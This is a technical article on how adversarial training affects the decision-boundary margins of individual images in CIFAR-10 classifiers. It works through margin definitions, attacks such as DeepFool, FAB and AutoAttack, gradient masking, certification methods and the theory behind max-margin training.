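# Decision-boundary margins and adversarial robustness: does robust training enlarge the margin of each vulnerable point?

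## What is a margin, and what makes a point vulnerable?

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. The picture is represented as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that much of the research on this subject uses, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image, each scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a raw score for each class from these numbers, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit.

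In networks with ordinary training, this boundary runs very close to ordinary images, so an attacker can push an image across it by changing the pixels slightly. The result is an adversarial example, a picture that looks unchanged to a person but gets the wrong label. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images perturbed to raise its loss as much as possible. This improves accuracy under attack. It could do so by moving the boundary away from every image that lay too close, or by moving it away from many of them and closer to others. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, pointed out that nobody knew which, and set out to measure it.

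How close two inputs are depends on the norm used to measure the difference between them. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed size in the chosen norm. A common choice, ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, lets the attacker shift each of the 3,072 values by up to about 0.031. A perturbation that changes every value by the maximum has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the numerical values of budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, remarks that neither norm is a perfect model of human perception; their advantage is that they define exactly what the attacker may do.

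### Two quantities called margin

Write $z_j(x)$ for the logit of class $j$ at input $x$, and $y$ for the true label. The logit margin is

$$\phi(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x),$$

which is positive exactly when the network classifies $x$ correctly. The input margin of a correctly classified $x$ is the distance to the nearest point on the boundary:

$$R(x) = \min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(x') = 0.$$

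Plain "margin" means the input margin. A point is vulnerable at budget ε if the network classifies it correctly and $R(x) < \varepsilon$.

Other names for $R(x)$ include "robust radius" and "minimum distortion". In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) follow the older usage from support vector machines and reserve "margin" for the smallest $R(x)$ over all training points, a single number for the whole dataset. They also warn that margins at the output and margins in input space are "very different". The logit margin can be computed with a single run of the network, while the input margin requires a search through input space. An exact search is intractable for deep networks, so researchers estimate the input margin with attacks.

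### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes the two margins differ only by a constant factor. Let $\phi(x) = w \cdot x + b$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this score by $w \cdot \delta$, so to reach the boundary the attacker needs $w \cdot \delta = -\phi(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

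The norm with index $q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual; the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. Every perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has size at least $\phi(x)/\|w\|_q$, and some perturbation attains that size, which gives

$$R(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|w\|_q}.$$

For $\phi(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, the point (2, 1) has a logit margin of 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The weight vector has ℓ2 norm 5, so the ℓ2 margin is 1, and the closest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2), reached by moving in the direction opposite the weight vector. The weight vector has ℓ1 norm 7, so the ℓ∞ margin is 5/7, or about 0.71, and an attacker can reach the boundary by lowering both coordinates by 5/7. With a budget of 0.8, the point is therefore vulnerable in ℓ∞ but safe in ℓ2.

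The ℓ1 norm in the denominator is also why high dimension helps an ℓ∞ attacker, as Zhao notes. Suppose each of 3,072 inputs has a weight of only 0.01. The ℓ1 norm is then 30.7, so a logit margin of 0.9 gives an ℓ∞ margin of 0.029, which is less than the 8/255 budget.

With more than two classes, there is one such boundary for each other class, and the margin is the distance to the nearest one, as *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) worked out. The nearest boundary may not be the one for the class with the second-highest score. If that class has a logit gap of 2 and a weight norm of 4, its boundary is at a distance of 2/4 = 0.5, while a class with a gap of 3 and a norm of 10 has a boundary at 3/10 = 0.3.

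A deep network has no single weight vector that applies to every point. Elsayed and colleagues approximate the distance to the decision boundary by replacing $w$ with the local gradient of the logit difference, which varies from image to image. As a result, an image with a larger logit margin can have a smaller approximate margin. For example, an image with a logit margin of 8 and a gradient norm of 40 has an approximate margin of 0.2, while one with a logit margin of 5 and a gradient norm of 5 has an approximate margin of 1.

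Rescaling the logits changes the logit margin but not the ℓ2 margin. If every logit in the worked example is multiplied by ten, the logit margin and the weight norm both rise from 5 to 50, while the ℓ2 margin stays at 1. The ℓ2 margin stays the same in any network, linear or not, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes no labels and so doesn't move the boundary. Distances measured in hidden layers also depend on scale. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) normalises them because rescaling can change them without affecting the classifications. Distances between images don't have this problem, because the pixel scale is fixed before the network processes the images.

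A logit margin guarantees a minimum input margin when the slope of $\phi$ is bounded. If $\phi$ can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the input margin is at least $\phi(x)/L$. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds on this relation. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies both $\phi(x)$ and $L$ by ten, so the bound does not change.

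### Robust accuracy is a margin distribution

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test points that stay correctly classified under every perturbation within the budget. These are the points that the network classifies correctly with a margin greater than ε. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0, and as ε grows it falls by the share of correctly classified points whose margins no longer exceed ε. A plot of robust accuracy against ε therefore shows the distribution of margins cumulatively. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, express the same fact as a sum, in which robust error equals natural error plus "boundary error". Boundary error is the share of vulnerable points, which the classifier gets right but which lie within ε of its boundary.

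Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, report such a curve for two CIFAR-10 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The standard network's accuracy is 95.25% on clean images, 51.43% at a budget of 0.1 and 1.91% at 0.25. Subtracting neighbouring values turns the curve into a histogram of margins:

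| ℓ2 margin | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, no margin | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| 0 to 0.1 | 43.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 49.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0% | 29.1% |
| 1 to 2 | 0% | 33.6% |
| Above 2 | 0% | 2.7% |

The measurements cover a small sample of 100 test images that both networks classify correctly. Each percentage is a count out of those 100 multiplied by the network's clean accuracy. Even with so few images, the shift is very large. About a quarter of all test images remain vulnerable at 0.5, the budget used to train the second network.

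The equivalence also gives a way to check margin estimates. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated the margins of all 10,000 test images for a range of robust models. They compared the share of correctly classified images with a margin above 8/255 to robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the usual benchmark. On average, the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

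A point's true margin determines its robustness in the same norm by definition. The open questions are empirical. Researchers have estimates of margins, or surrogates that are easier to compute, such as the logit margin, and either may mislead. Large margins on training images may not carry over to unseen ones. A percentage over a test set also doesn't show what happened to any particular image.

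### What adversarial training optimises

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimum over the network's parameters $\theta$ of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, usually cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The inner maximum has no closed form, so they approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point within the budget, PGD repeats the step

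$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \big).$$

Each step changes every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any value outside the permitted range back into it. The step uses the sign of the gradient because, if the loss were linear, the best ℓ∞ attack would move every coordinate by the full allowance in the direction of that sign. The ℓ1 norm appeared earlier for the same reason. After the last step, the training algorithm updates $\theta$ to lower the loss at the perturbed image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, on the 0–255 pixel scale. In 2017 their network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 50.0% against the seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one, which shows that measured robust accuracy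 depends on the strength of the attack.

This objective does not include the margin, but the two are connected. If the worst-case loss at an image is below log 2, about 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability everywhere within the budget, so the margin must exceed ε. PGD may miss the worst case, so a low training loss does not prove that the margin exceeds ε. As Xu and colleagues stress, the objective also applies the same ε to every image, however near or far its boundary lies.

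TRADES, the variant that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits the loss in two:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output at $x$. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images. The second compares the output at the perturbed image with the output at the clean one, and the true label plays no part in it. Its purpose is to push the boundary away from the data, though on an image the network gets wrong it steadies the wrong answer. The weight 1/λ sets the balance. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, raising it from 1 to 6 lifted accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack from 49.14% to 56.61% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%.

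### Three readings of "training enlarges margins"

The claim that robust training enlarges margins can mean that the average margin grows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues score a classifier by its mean minimal perturbation over the test set, with each perturbation divided by the norm of its image. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge ranked defences by mean ℓ2 distance to failure, and TRADES won with a mean distance 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. The claim can also mean that the whole distribution of margins shifts upward, so that robust accuracy rises at every perturbation budget. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* uses this sense for margins at the network's output, treating adversarial training as a way to raise the clean-margin distribution. The most demanding version, which Xu and colleagues examine, is that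 the margin of each vulnerable point grows.

Four points suffice to show that the average and the distribution can improve while a vulnerable point loses. Let the budget be 8, with margins in units of 1/255:

| Point | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 3 |
| D | 12 | 14 |

The average margin rises from 6 to 8.5. Sorted by size, the margins change from 2, 4, 6 and 12 to 3, 7, 10 and 14, so robust accuracy is at least as high as before at every budget, and at a budget of 8 it doubles from 25% to 50%. The smallest margin, which *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) uses as its measure of robustness, rises from 2 to 3. But point C's margin falls from 6 to 3, so an attacker with a budget of 5 can now break it and previously could not. Robust accuracy at a budget of 8 does not reflect this loss because C was already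 vulnerable at that budget.

The average margin can also fall while the margin of every vulnerable point grows. This would happen if A, B and C each gained 1 while D fell from 12 to 8.5.

The min-max objective allows what happened to C. It averages the loss over images, so an update that lowers the loss on A and B by more than it raises the loss on C still lowers the objective. "Before" and "after" can refer to two finished networks or to the two sides of a single update. Xu and colleagues use the second meaning and study the rate at which each point's margin changes as the parameters change. Either comparison requires tracking the same image across both sets of parameters, which a robust-accuracy curve doesn't do. In Paiton and colleagues' sample of 100 images, five lie within 0.1 of the adversarially trained network's boundary, while 54 lie farther than 0.1 from the standard network's.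 Judging from the accuracies alone, the five could be among the 54, in which case their margins were larger in the standard network.

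## How is the distance to the boundary measured, and what does it leave out?

In a ReLU network, a common kind of image classifier, each unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units output zero, the network is linear, and the formula for linear classifiers gives the distance to the boundary. But $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ such choices, each valid in its own region of input space, and the closest point on the boundary could lie in any of these regions. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that finding this minimum distance is NP-hard, so no known method for finding it stays practical as networks grow.

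Researchers bound the margin from above and below. If an attack finds a misclassified image at a distance of 0.3, the margin is at most 0.3. If a certificate proves that no misclassified image lies within 0.1, the margin is at least 0.1. The point is then safe at any perturbation budget below 0.1 and vulnerable at any budget above 0.3, but its status is unknown in between.

When the upper and lower bounds on a margin are far apart, it is hard to tell whether the margin grew. Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 5 before a training update and at distance 6 after it, while the true margins are 4.9 and 4.5. The attack's estimate rose even though the margin shrank. Growth is certain only if the lower bound after the update exceeds the upper bound before it, and certificates for large networks are rarely tight enough for that. In practice, most of the evidence on how margins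 change compares one attack result with another, so its reliability depends heavily on how good the attacks are.

### Searching for the closest boundary point

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced, does this by applying the linear formula repeatedly. At the current point $x_i$, it replaces the logit margin $\phi$ with its linear approximation and moves to the nearest point where that approximation is zero:

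$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{\phi(x_i)}{\|\nabla \phi(x_i)\|_2^2}\, \nabla \phi(x_i).$$

DeepFool then recomputes the gradient and repeats the step until the label changes. With more than two classes, each step moves toward the nearest linearised boundary. Because the steps tend to converge on the boundary without crossing it, DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2%.

Suppose $\phi(x) = x_1^2 + 3x_2 - 2$ and the starting point is (2, 1), with no limits on pixel values. The logit margin there is 5 and the gradient is (4, 3), which has length 5. The first step subtracts 5/25 × (4, 3) = (0.8, 0.6) and arrives at (1.2, 0.4). $\phi$ is still 0.64 at that point, whereas a single step would reach the boundary of a linear classifier. Two more steps reach (1.09, 0.27), where $\phi$ is almost exactly zero, at a distance of 1.165 from the start. The closest boundary point is (1.27, 0.13), at a distance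 of 1.136, so the estimate is 2.5% too high even before the final lengthening.

The error arises because each step after the first moves toward the boundary nearest to the current point, without reference to the starting point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method is greedy and may not reach the minimum. It was still a large improvement on the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation was 12% of the image's norm with the fast gradient sign method and 2.3% with DeepFool, so the fivefold difference in apparent robustness came entirely from the measurement.

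DeepFool is fast enough to run repeatedly during training. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions to follow average margins from epoch to epoch. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and tried again until it succeeded.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein proposed in their 2019 paper, starts from the same linearisation and keeps the search close to the original image. Let $P$ be the projection onto the linearised boundary, restricted to valid pixel values. DeepFool ignores those limits when it projects and clips the result afterwards, which can move the point off the linearised boundary. Leaving out a small overshoot, a FAB step is

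$$x_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,P(x_0), \qquad \alpha = \min\left\{\frac{d_i}{d_i + d_0},\ \alpha_{\max}\right\},$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, and $d_i$ and $d_0$ are the distances from $x_i$ and $x_0$ to the linearised boundary. For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein set $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0.1.

In the example, the first step is the same as DeepFool's because $x_i$ and $x_0$ coincide. At the second step, the current point (1.2, 0.4) projects to (1.096, 0.270), and the original point projects to (1.291, 0.114). The formula for $\alpha$ gives 0.128, which is capped at 0.1, so the mixture is (1.115, 0.254). Its distance from the start is 1.157, slightly less than the 1.162 for DeepFool's second point.

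The larger gains come after FAB crosses the boundary. It moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and resumes the search from there, following the boundary to successively smaller perturbations. At the end, it searches the line between the best adversarial example and the original image for the point where the label changes. Croce and Hein also repeat the whole search from random starting points near the image.

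They compared attacks on six networks (three for CIFAR-10 and three for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits), using five budgets for each network. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over all thirty cases. Every figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the lowest is the closest to it.

| Attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 58.8% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 46.1% | 44.9% |
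| FAB, 100 restarts | 45.5% | 35.6% |

In its worst ℓ2 case, DeepFool gave a robust accuracy 91.4 percentage points higher than the best attack did. PGD slightly outperformed FAB in both of these norms on a reduced version of ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs.

### Testing at a fixed budget

PGD and similar attacks search for any misclassified image within a preset budget, so they give only a success or failure for each image, not a distance. Points A and C in the earlier four-point example would therefore fail a test at 8/255 both before and after training, although one margin grew and the other shrank. A minimum-norm attack would measure both changes, and a single run also gives robust accuracy at every budget. A fixed-budget attack gives a rough distance only when repeated at several budgets.

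The standard fixed-budget test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled from four attacks. Two of them are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, check progress at intervals, and halve the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. After halving, they resume from the best point so far. One version raises the cross-entropy loss. The other raises the difference-of-logits ratio,

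$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the logit margin, and the division removes the effect of the logits' scale. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The third attack is FAB, aimed at the same nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 random trials and uses only the network's output scores, never its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

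Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences that use no randomness at test time. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight.

AutoAttack's figure is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger or better-adapted attack sometimes finds adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, therefore lists each model's AutoAttack result next to its best known accuracy, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

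### When an attack misses the boundary

Many of those drops were due to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attack. The simplest cause is the scale of the logits. With $p_j$ for the predicted probability of class $j$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x z_j.$$

If the network assigns the true class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_j$ is close to 0 and the gradient nearly vanishes. A logit margin of 120 gives the next class a probability of about $10^{-52}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and PGD doesn't move. Multiplying the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it doesn't change the boundary.

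Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training. At 8/255, PGD on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 90.2%. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling, because a constant factor on the logits cancels out in its projection step.

"Minimally distorted adversarial examples with a fast adaptive boundary attack", which introduced FAB, concluded that the attack does not suffer from gradient masking. The same researchers' AutoAttack results contradict this. On one CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44% and the four attacks together cut it to 18.50%. A margin study relying on FAB alone would have reported that every correctly classified image had a margin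 above the budget of 0.031, when more than three-quarters of them were vulnerable.

Even when gradients are informative, an attack may also settle on a boundary point that is closer than those around it but not the closest overall, perhaps because the closest point lies on the boundary with a different class. Aiming FAB at each of the nine other classes in turn gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version for 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 networks, usually by less than one percentage point. For one network trained to maximise input margins directly, however, robust accuracy was 47.18% under untargeted FAB, 42.47% under targeted FAB and 41.44% under the full AutoAttack.

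Several checks can expose these failures. Dividing the logits by a constant should leave the estimates unchanged. If a gradient-free attack beats the gradient-based ones, as Square Attack did above, the gradients are probably misleading. If more iterations or restarts keep lowering the estimate, the search has not converged. Accuracy should also reach zero once the budget is large enough to turn any image into any other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method failed this check on some datasets, however large they made ε. Passing all these checks makes an estimate more credible but doesn't prove it is close to the true margin.

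Ngnawé and colleagues also checked one attack's distances against robust accuracy under another attack. They estimated margins using untargeted FAB with no limit on the perturbation's size, so that it would return a distance for every image. The average gaps from AutoAttack's robust accuracy were 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, equivalent to a net 130 and 48 of the 10,000 test images falling on different sides of 8/255.

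That is good agreement for a population, but it is weaker evidence about individual margins. The check uses only one budget, so an image with a true margin of 2/255 and an estimate of 6/255 passes it. AutoAttack also contains a version of FAB, so the two results are not independent. The average also includes networks on which FAB does worse. Croce and Hein measured a gap of nearly six points for the network trained to maximise margins, which was one of the 19 CIFAR-10 models that Ngnawé and colleagues studied.

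### Proving that no boundary is near

A lower bound has to hold against every possible perturbation, including those no attack has found. One such bound is $\phi(x)/L$, which appeared earlier and applies when $\phi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A Lipschitz constant of the whole network limits the vector of logits $z$ instead: a perturbation $\delta$ changes $z$ by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, measured in the ℓ2 norm. The difference $z_y - z_j$ is the product of the logit vector with a vector containing one 1, one −1 and zeros, whose length is √2. It can therefore change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. Before the perturbation, this difference is at least $\phi(x)$ for every wrong class $j$, so afterwards

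$$z_y(x+\delta) - z_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \phi(x) - \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The label cannot change while the right-hand side is positive, which gives

$$R(x) \ge \frac{\phi(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and a logit margin of 0.5, the certified distance is 0.35.

It is hard to find a valid $L$ that is small. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector gives a valid $L$, but it is usually far too large. Ten layers that each stretch by at most 3 give $L$ = 59,049, and a logit margin of 10 then certifies a distance of only 0.00012. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* describes such bounds for standard pretrained networks as vacuous. Lipschitz networks restrict the architecture to guarantee a small $L$, but this lowers clean accuracy and rules out using an existing network.

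Exact verification uses a solver that represents each ReLU unit as a choice between two linear cases and determines whether any combination of choices permits a misclassified image within the budget. Given enough time, the solver either finds such an image or proves that none exists, and repeating the search at different budgets closes in on the true margin. Ngnawé and colleagues noted in 2024 that such methods were practical only up to about 100,000 activations. Faster methods replace the two cases with looser constraints, so they may fail to certify a point that is safe. Large convolutional networks and transformers were difficult even for these faster methods.

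Randomised smoothing certifies a modified classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and each noisy copy receives the leading label with probability $p$ above one half, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, that distance is 0.64. Because $p$ is estimated from a finite sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. Each prediction takes hundreds to thousands of runs of the network. The certified distance applies only to the majority vote, and the original network's boundary may be much closer.

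### What a single distance leaves out

Even an exact margin depends on the norm. For an image with $d$ numbers, the margins in the two norms satisfy

$$R_\infty(x) \le R_2(x) \le \sqrt{d}\; R_\infty(x).$$

For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so an image with an ℓ2 margin of 1 could have an ℓ∞ margin anywhere from 0.018 to 1. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 guarantees only that the ℓ∞ margin is at least 0.009, or 2.3/255.

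Changing the norm can also reverse which of two images is farther from the boundary. Suppose the network is nearly linear around each image. Image A has an ℓ2 margin of 1, and its logit margin depends equally on all 3,072 input values. Image B has an ℓ2 margin of 0.8, and its logit margin depends equally on only 100 of them. Dividing each ℓ2 margin by the square root of the number of values involved gives ℓ∞ margins of about 0.018 for A and 0.08 for B. A is farther from the boundary in ℓ2, but only A is vulnerable at 8/255 in ℓ∞. A training method that enlarges the margin of every vulnerable point in one norm could therefore shrink some margins in another.

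The norm can also affect how reliable the measurement is. Croce and Hein found that other attacks greatly overestimated the robustness of an MNIST network, adversarially trained in ℓ∞, to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, where FAB still found small ones.

A margin also measures the distance to the boundary only in the direction where it is closest. Paiton and colleagues searched in other directions too, using the 100 images whose margins appeared earlier and the same two ResNet-50 networks. For each image, they looked for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The table below converts the networks' accuracies at each distance into the number of images, out of 100, for which the search found the boundary within that distance.

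| Training and ℓ2 distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Standard, 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial, 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial, 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

In the standard network, the boundary lies within 0.25 of most images in at least ten perpendicular directions. In the adversarially trained network, 28 images are vulnerable at the training budget of 0.5, but the search found a second perpendicular direction within that budget for only seven of them. The ordinary definition treats an image as equally vulnerable whether it has one such direction or ten. Training could therefore remove nine of the ten without changing the margin, as long as the closest one remained. The counts are minimums because each search is an attack and may miss a closer boundary.

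Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the adversarial directions they had found. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as the number of dimensions increased, which is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. They found the same pattern in a larger WideResNet-70.

In their curvature measurements on 50 of the images, adversarial training made the boundary flatter near those images. DeepFool and FAB both treat the boundary as locally flat, so their errors are probably smaller on adversarially trained networks than on standard ones, unless gradient masking interferes. Comparing the two kinds of network may therefore slightly understate how much their margins differ.

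The distance to the boundary also doesn't measure what share of an image's neighbourhood the network misclassifies. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that two images at the same distance can have unequal unsafe regions around them, and that estimating average robustness over a neighbourhood remains an open problem. In high dimensions, the misclassified share can be tiny even for a very vulnerable image. Suppose a flat boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image, and we add random perturbations of length 0.5. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction of the boundary, so the typical movement towards the boundary is only 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009. Fewer than one in $10^{28}$ of these perturbations would cross it, but an attacker who knows the direction can reach it with a perturbation of length 0.1.

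Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, instead measure how much boundary there is in a region. In an $n$-dimensional input space, the boundary is a surface of $n-1$ dimensions, and its "volume" is the equivalent of surface area. The method uses a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939, which implies that the points within a small distance ε of a smooth surface of area $A$ fill a volume of approximately $2\varepsilon A$. The share of randomly sampled points that lie within ε of the boundary is therefore proportional to the boundary's area in the sampled region.

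Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 random points for each measurement and used the fast gradient sign method to test whether the boundary lay within ε of each one. They sampled from cubes around the training images, and separately from cubes around boundary points between training images of different classes. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the cubes extended 0.05 from the centre in every coordinate, and ε was 0.0025 around the training images and 0.0005 around the boundary points. They trained ten networks at each dropout rate from 0 to 0.5, in steps of 0.1. Dropout randomly disables units during training to limit overfitting.

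For convolutional networks, the boundary volume around the training images was lowest at or near the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the minimum was at dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.3, and accuracy levelled off from 0.3 upwards. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout over the same range, so a network could have less boundary near its training images and more elsewhere. Results were less consistent for fully connected networks. On MNIST, as dropout increased, the volume between classes fell with one optimiser and rose with another.

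These volumes are a poor measure of any one image's margin. An image is vulnerable if even a small stretch of boundary lies just inside the budget, though that stretch adds almost no volume. A large stretch just outside the budget adds a lot of volume without making the image vulnerable. The measurements are also lower bounds, because the fast gradient sign method can miss a nearby boundary, particularly where gradients vanish. Burfitt and colleagues compared the volumes only with clean accuracy and included no adversarially trained networks, so their experiments don't show whether robust training reduces the amount of boundary around an image or only moves it farther away.

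## Does adversarial training maximise margins in theory?

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018, published 2020) proved in *MMA Training* that training can enlarge the margin of any one point by raising the logit margin at that point's closest boundary point. They built Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training on this result and also analysed adversarial training with a fixed attack budget.

### Enlarging one margin

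Write $x^*$ for the closest boundary point of an image $x$, so that $R(x) = \|x^* - x\|$. The difficulty is that changing the parameters $\theta$ moves the boundary, and $x^*$ moves with it. The argument is simplest in the ℓ2 norm. The logit margin is zero at the closest boundary point both before and after a small change $d\theta$, so the movement $dx^*$ has to cancel the effect of that change:

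$$\nabla_x \phi(x^*) \cdot dx^* + \nabla_\theta \phi(x^*) \cdot d\theta = 0.$$

The line from $x$ to $x^*$ meets the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise some neighbouring boundary point would be closer. It therefore runs in the direction in which $\phi$ falls fastest, $u = -\nabla_x \phi(x^*) / \|\nabla_x \phi(x^*)\|_2$. Only movement along this line changes the distance, so $dR = u \cdot dx^*$. Substituting the first equation gives

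$$dR = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(x^*) \cdot d\theta}{\|\nabla_x \phi(x^*)\|_2}.$$

The denominator is positive, so any small parameter change that raises $\phi$ at $x^*$ enlarges the margin. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but the training rule that follows, gradient descent on the loss at $x^*$, is correct.) Xu and colleagues later used the same derivative to define the speed of the boundary.

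In the earlier linear example, $\phi(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, the point (2, 1) had a margin of 1 and its closest boundary point was (1.4, 0.2). Raising the first weight to 3.1 raises $\phi$ at the boundary point by 0.14. Dividing this by the gradient's length, 5, gives a predicted margin increase of 0.028, to 1.028, which is correct to three decimals. Using the rise in $\phi$ at (2, 1) instead, which is 0.2, would give 1.04, which is too high because the larger weight also makes $\phi$ steeper.

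The proof assumes that the closest boundary point $x^*$ is unique, that the norm and the network are smooth near it, and that a certain matrix of derivatives has full rank, so that $x^*$ moves smoothly. ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm are not smooth, so for them Ding and colleagues proved a weaker result, that some direction in parameter space lowers the loss at $x^*$ and moving that way enlarges the margin. Both results concern one point at a time. A real update sums gradients from many images, and may lower $\phi$ at the closest boundary point of some of them.

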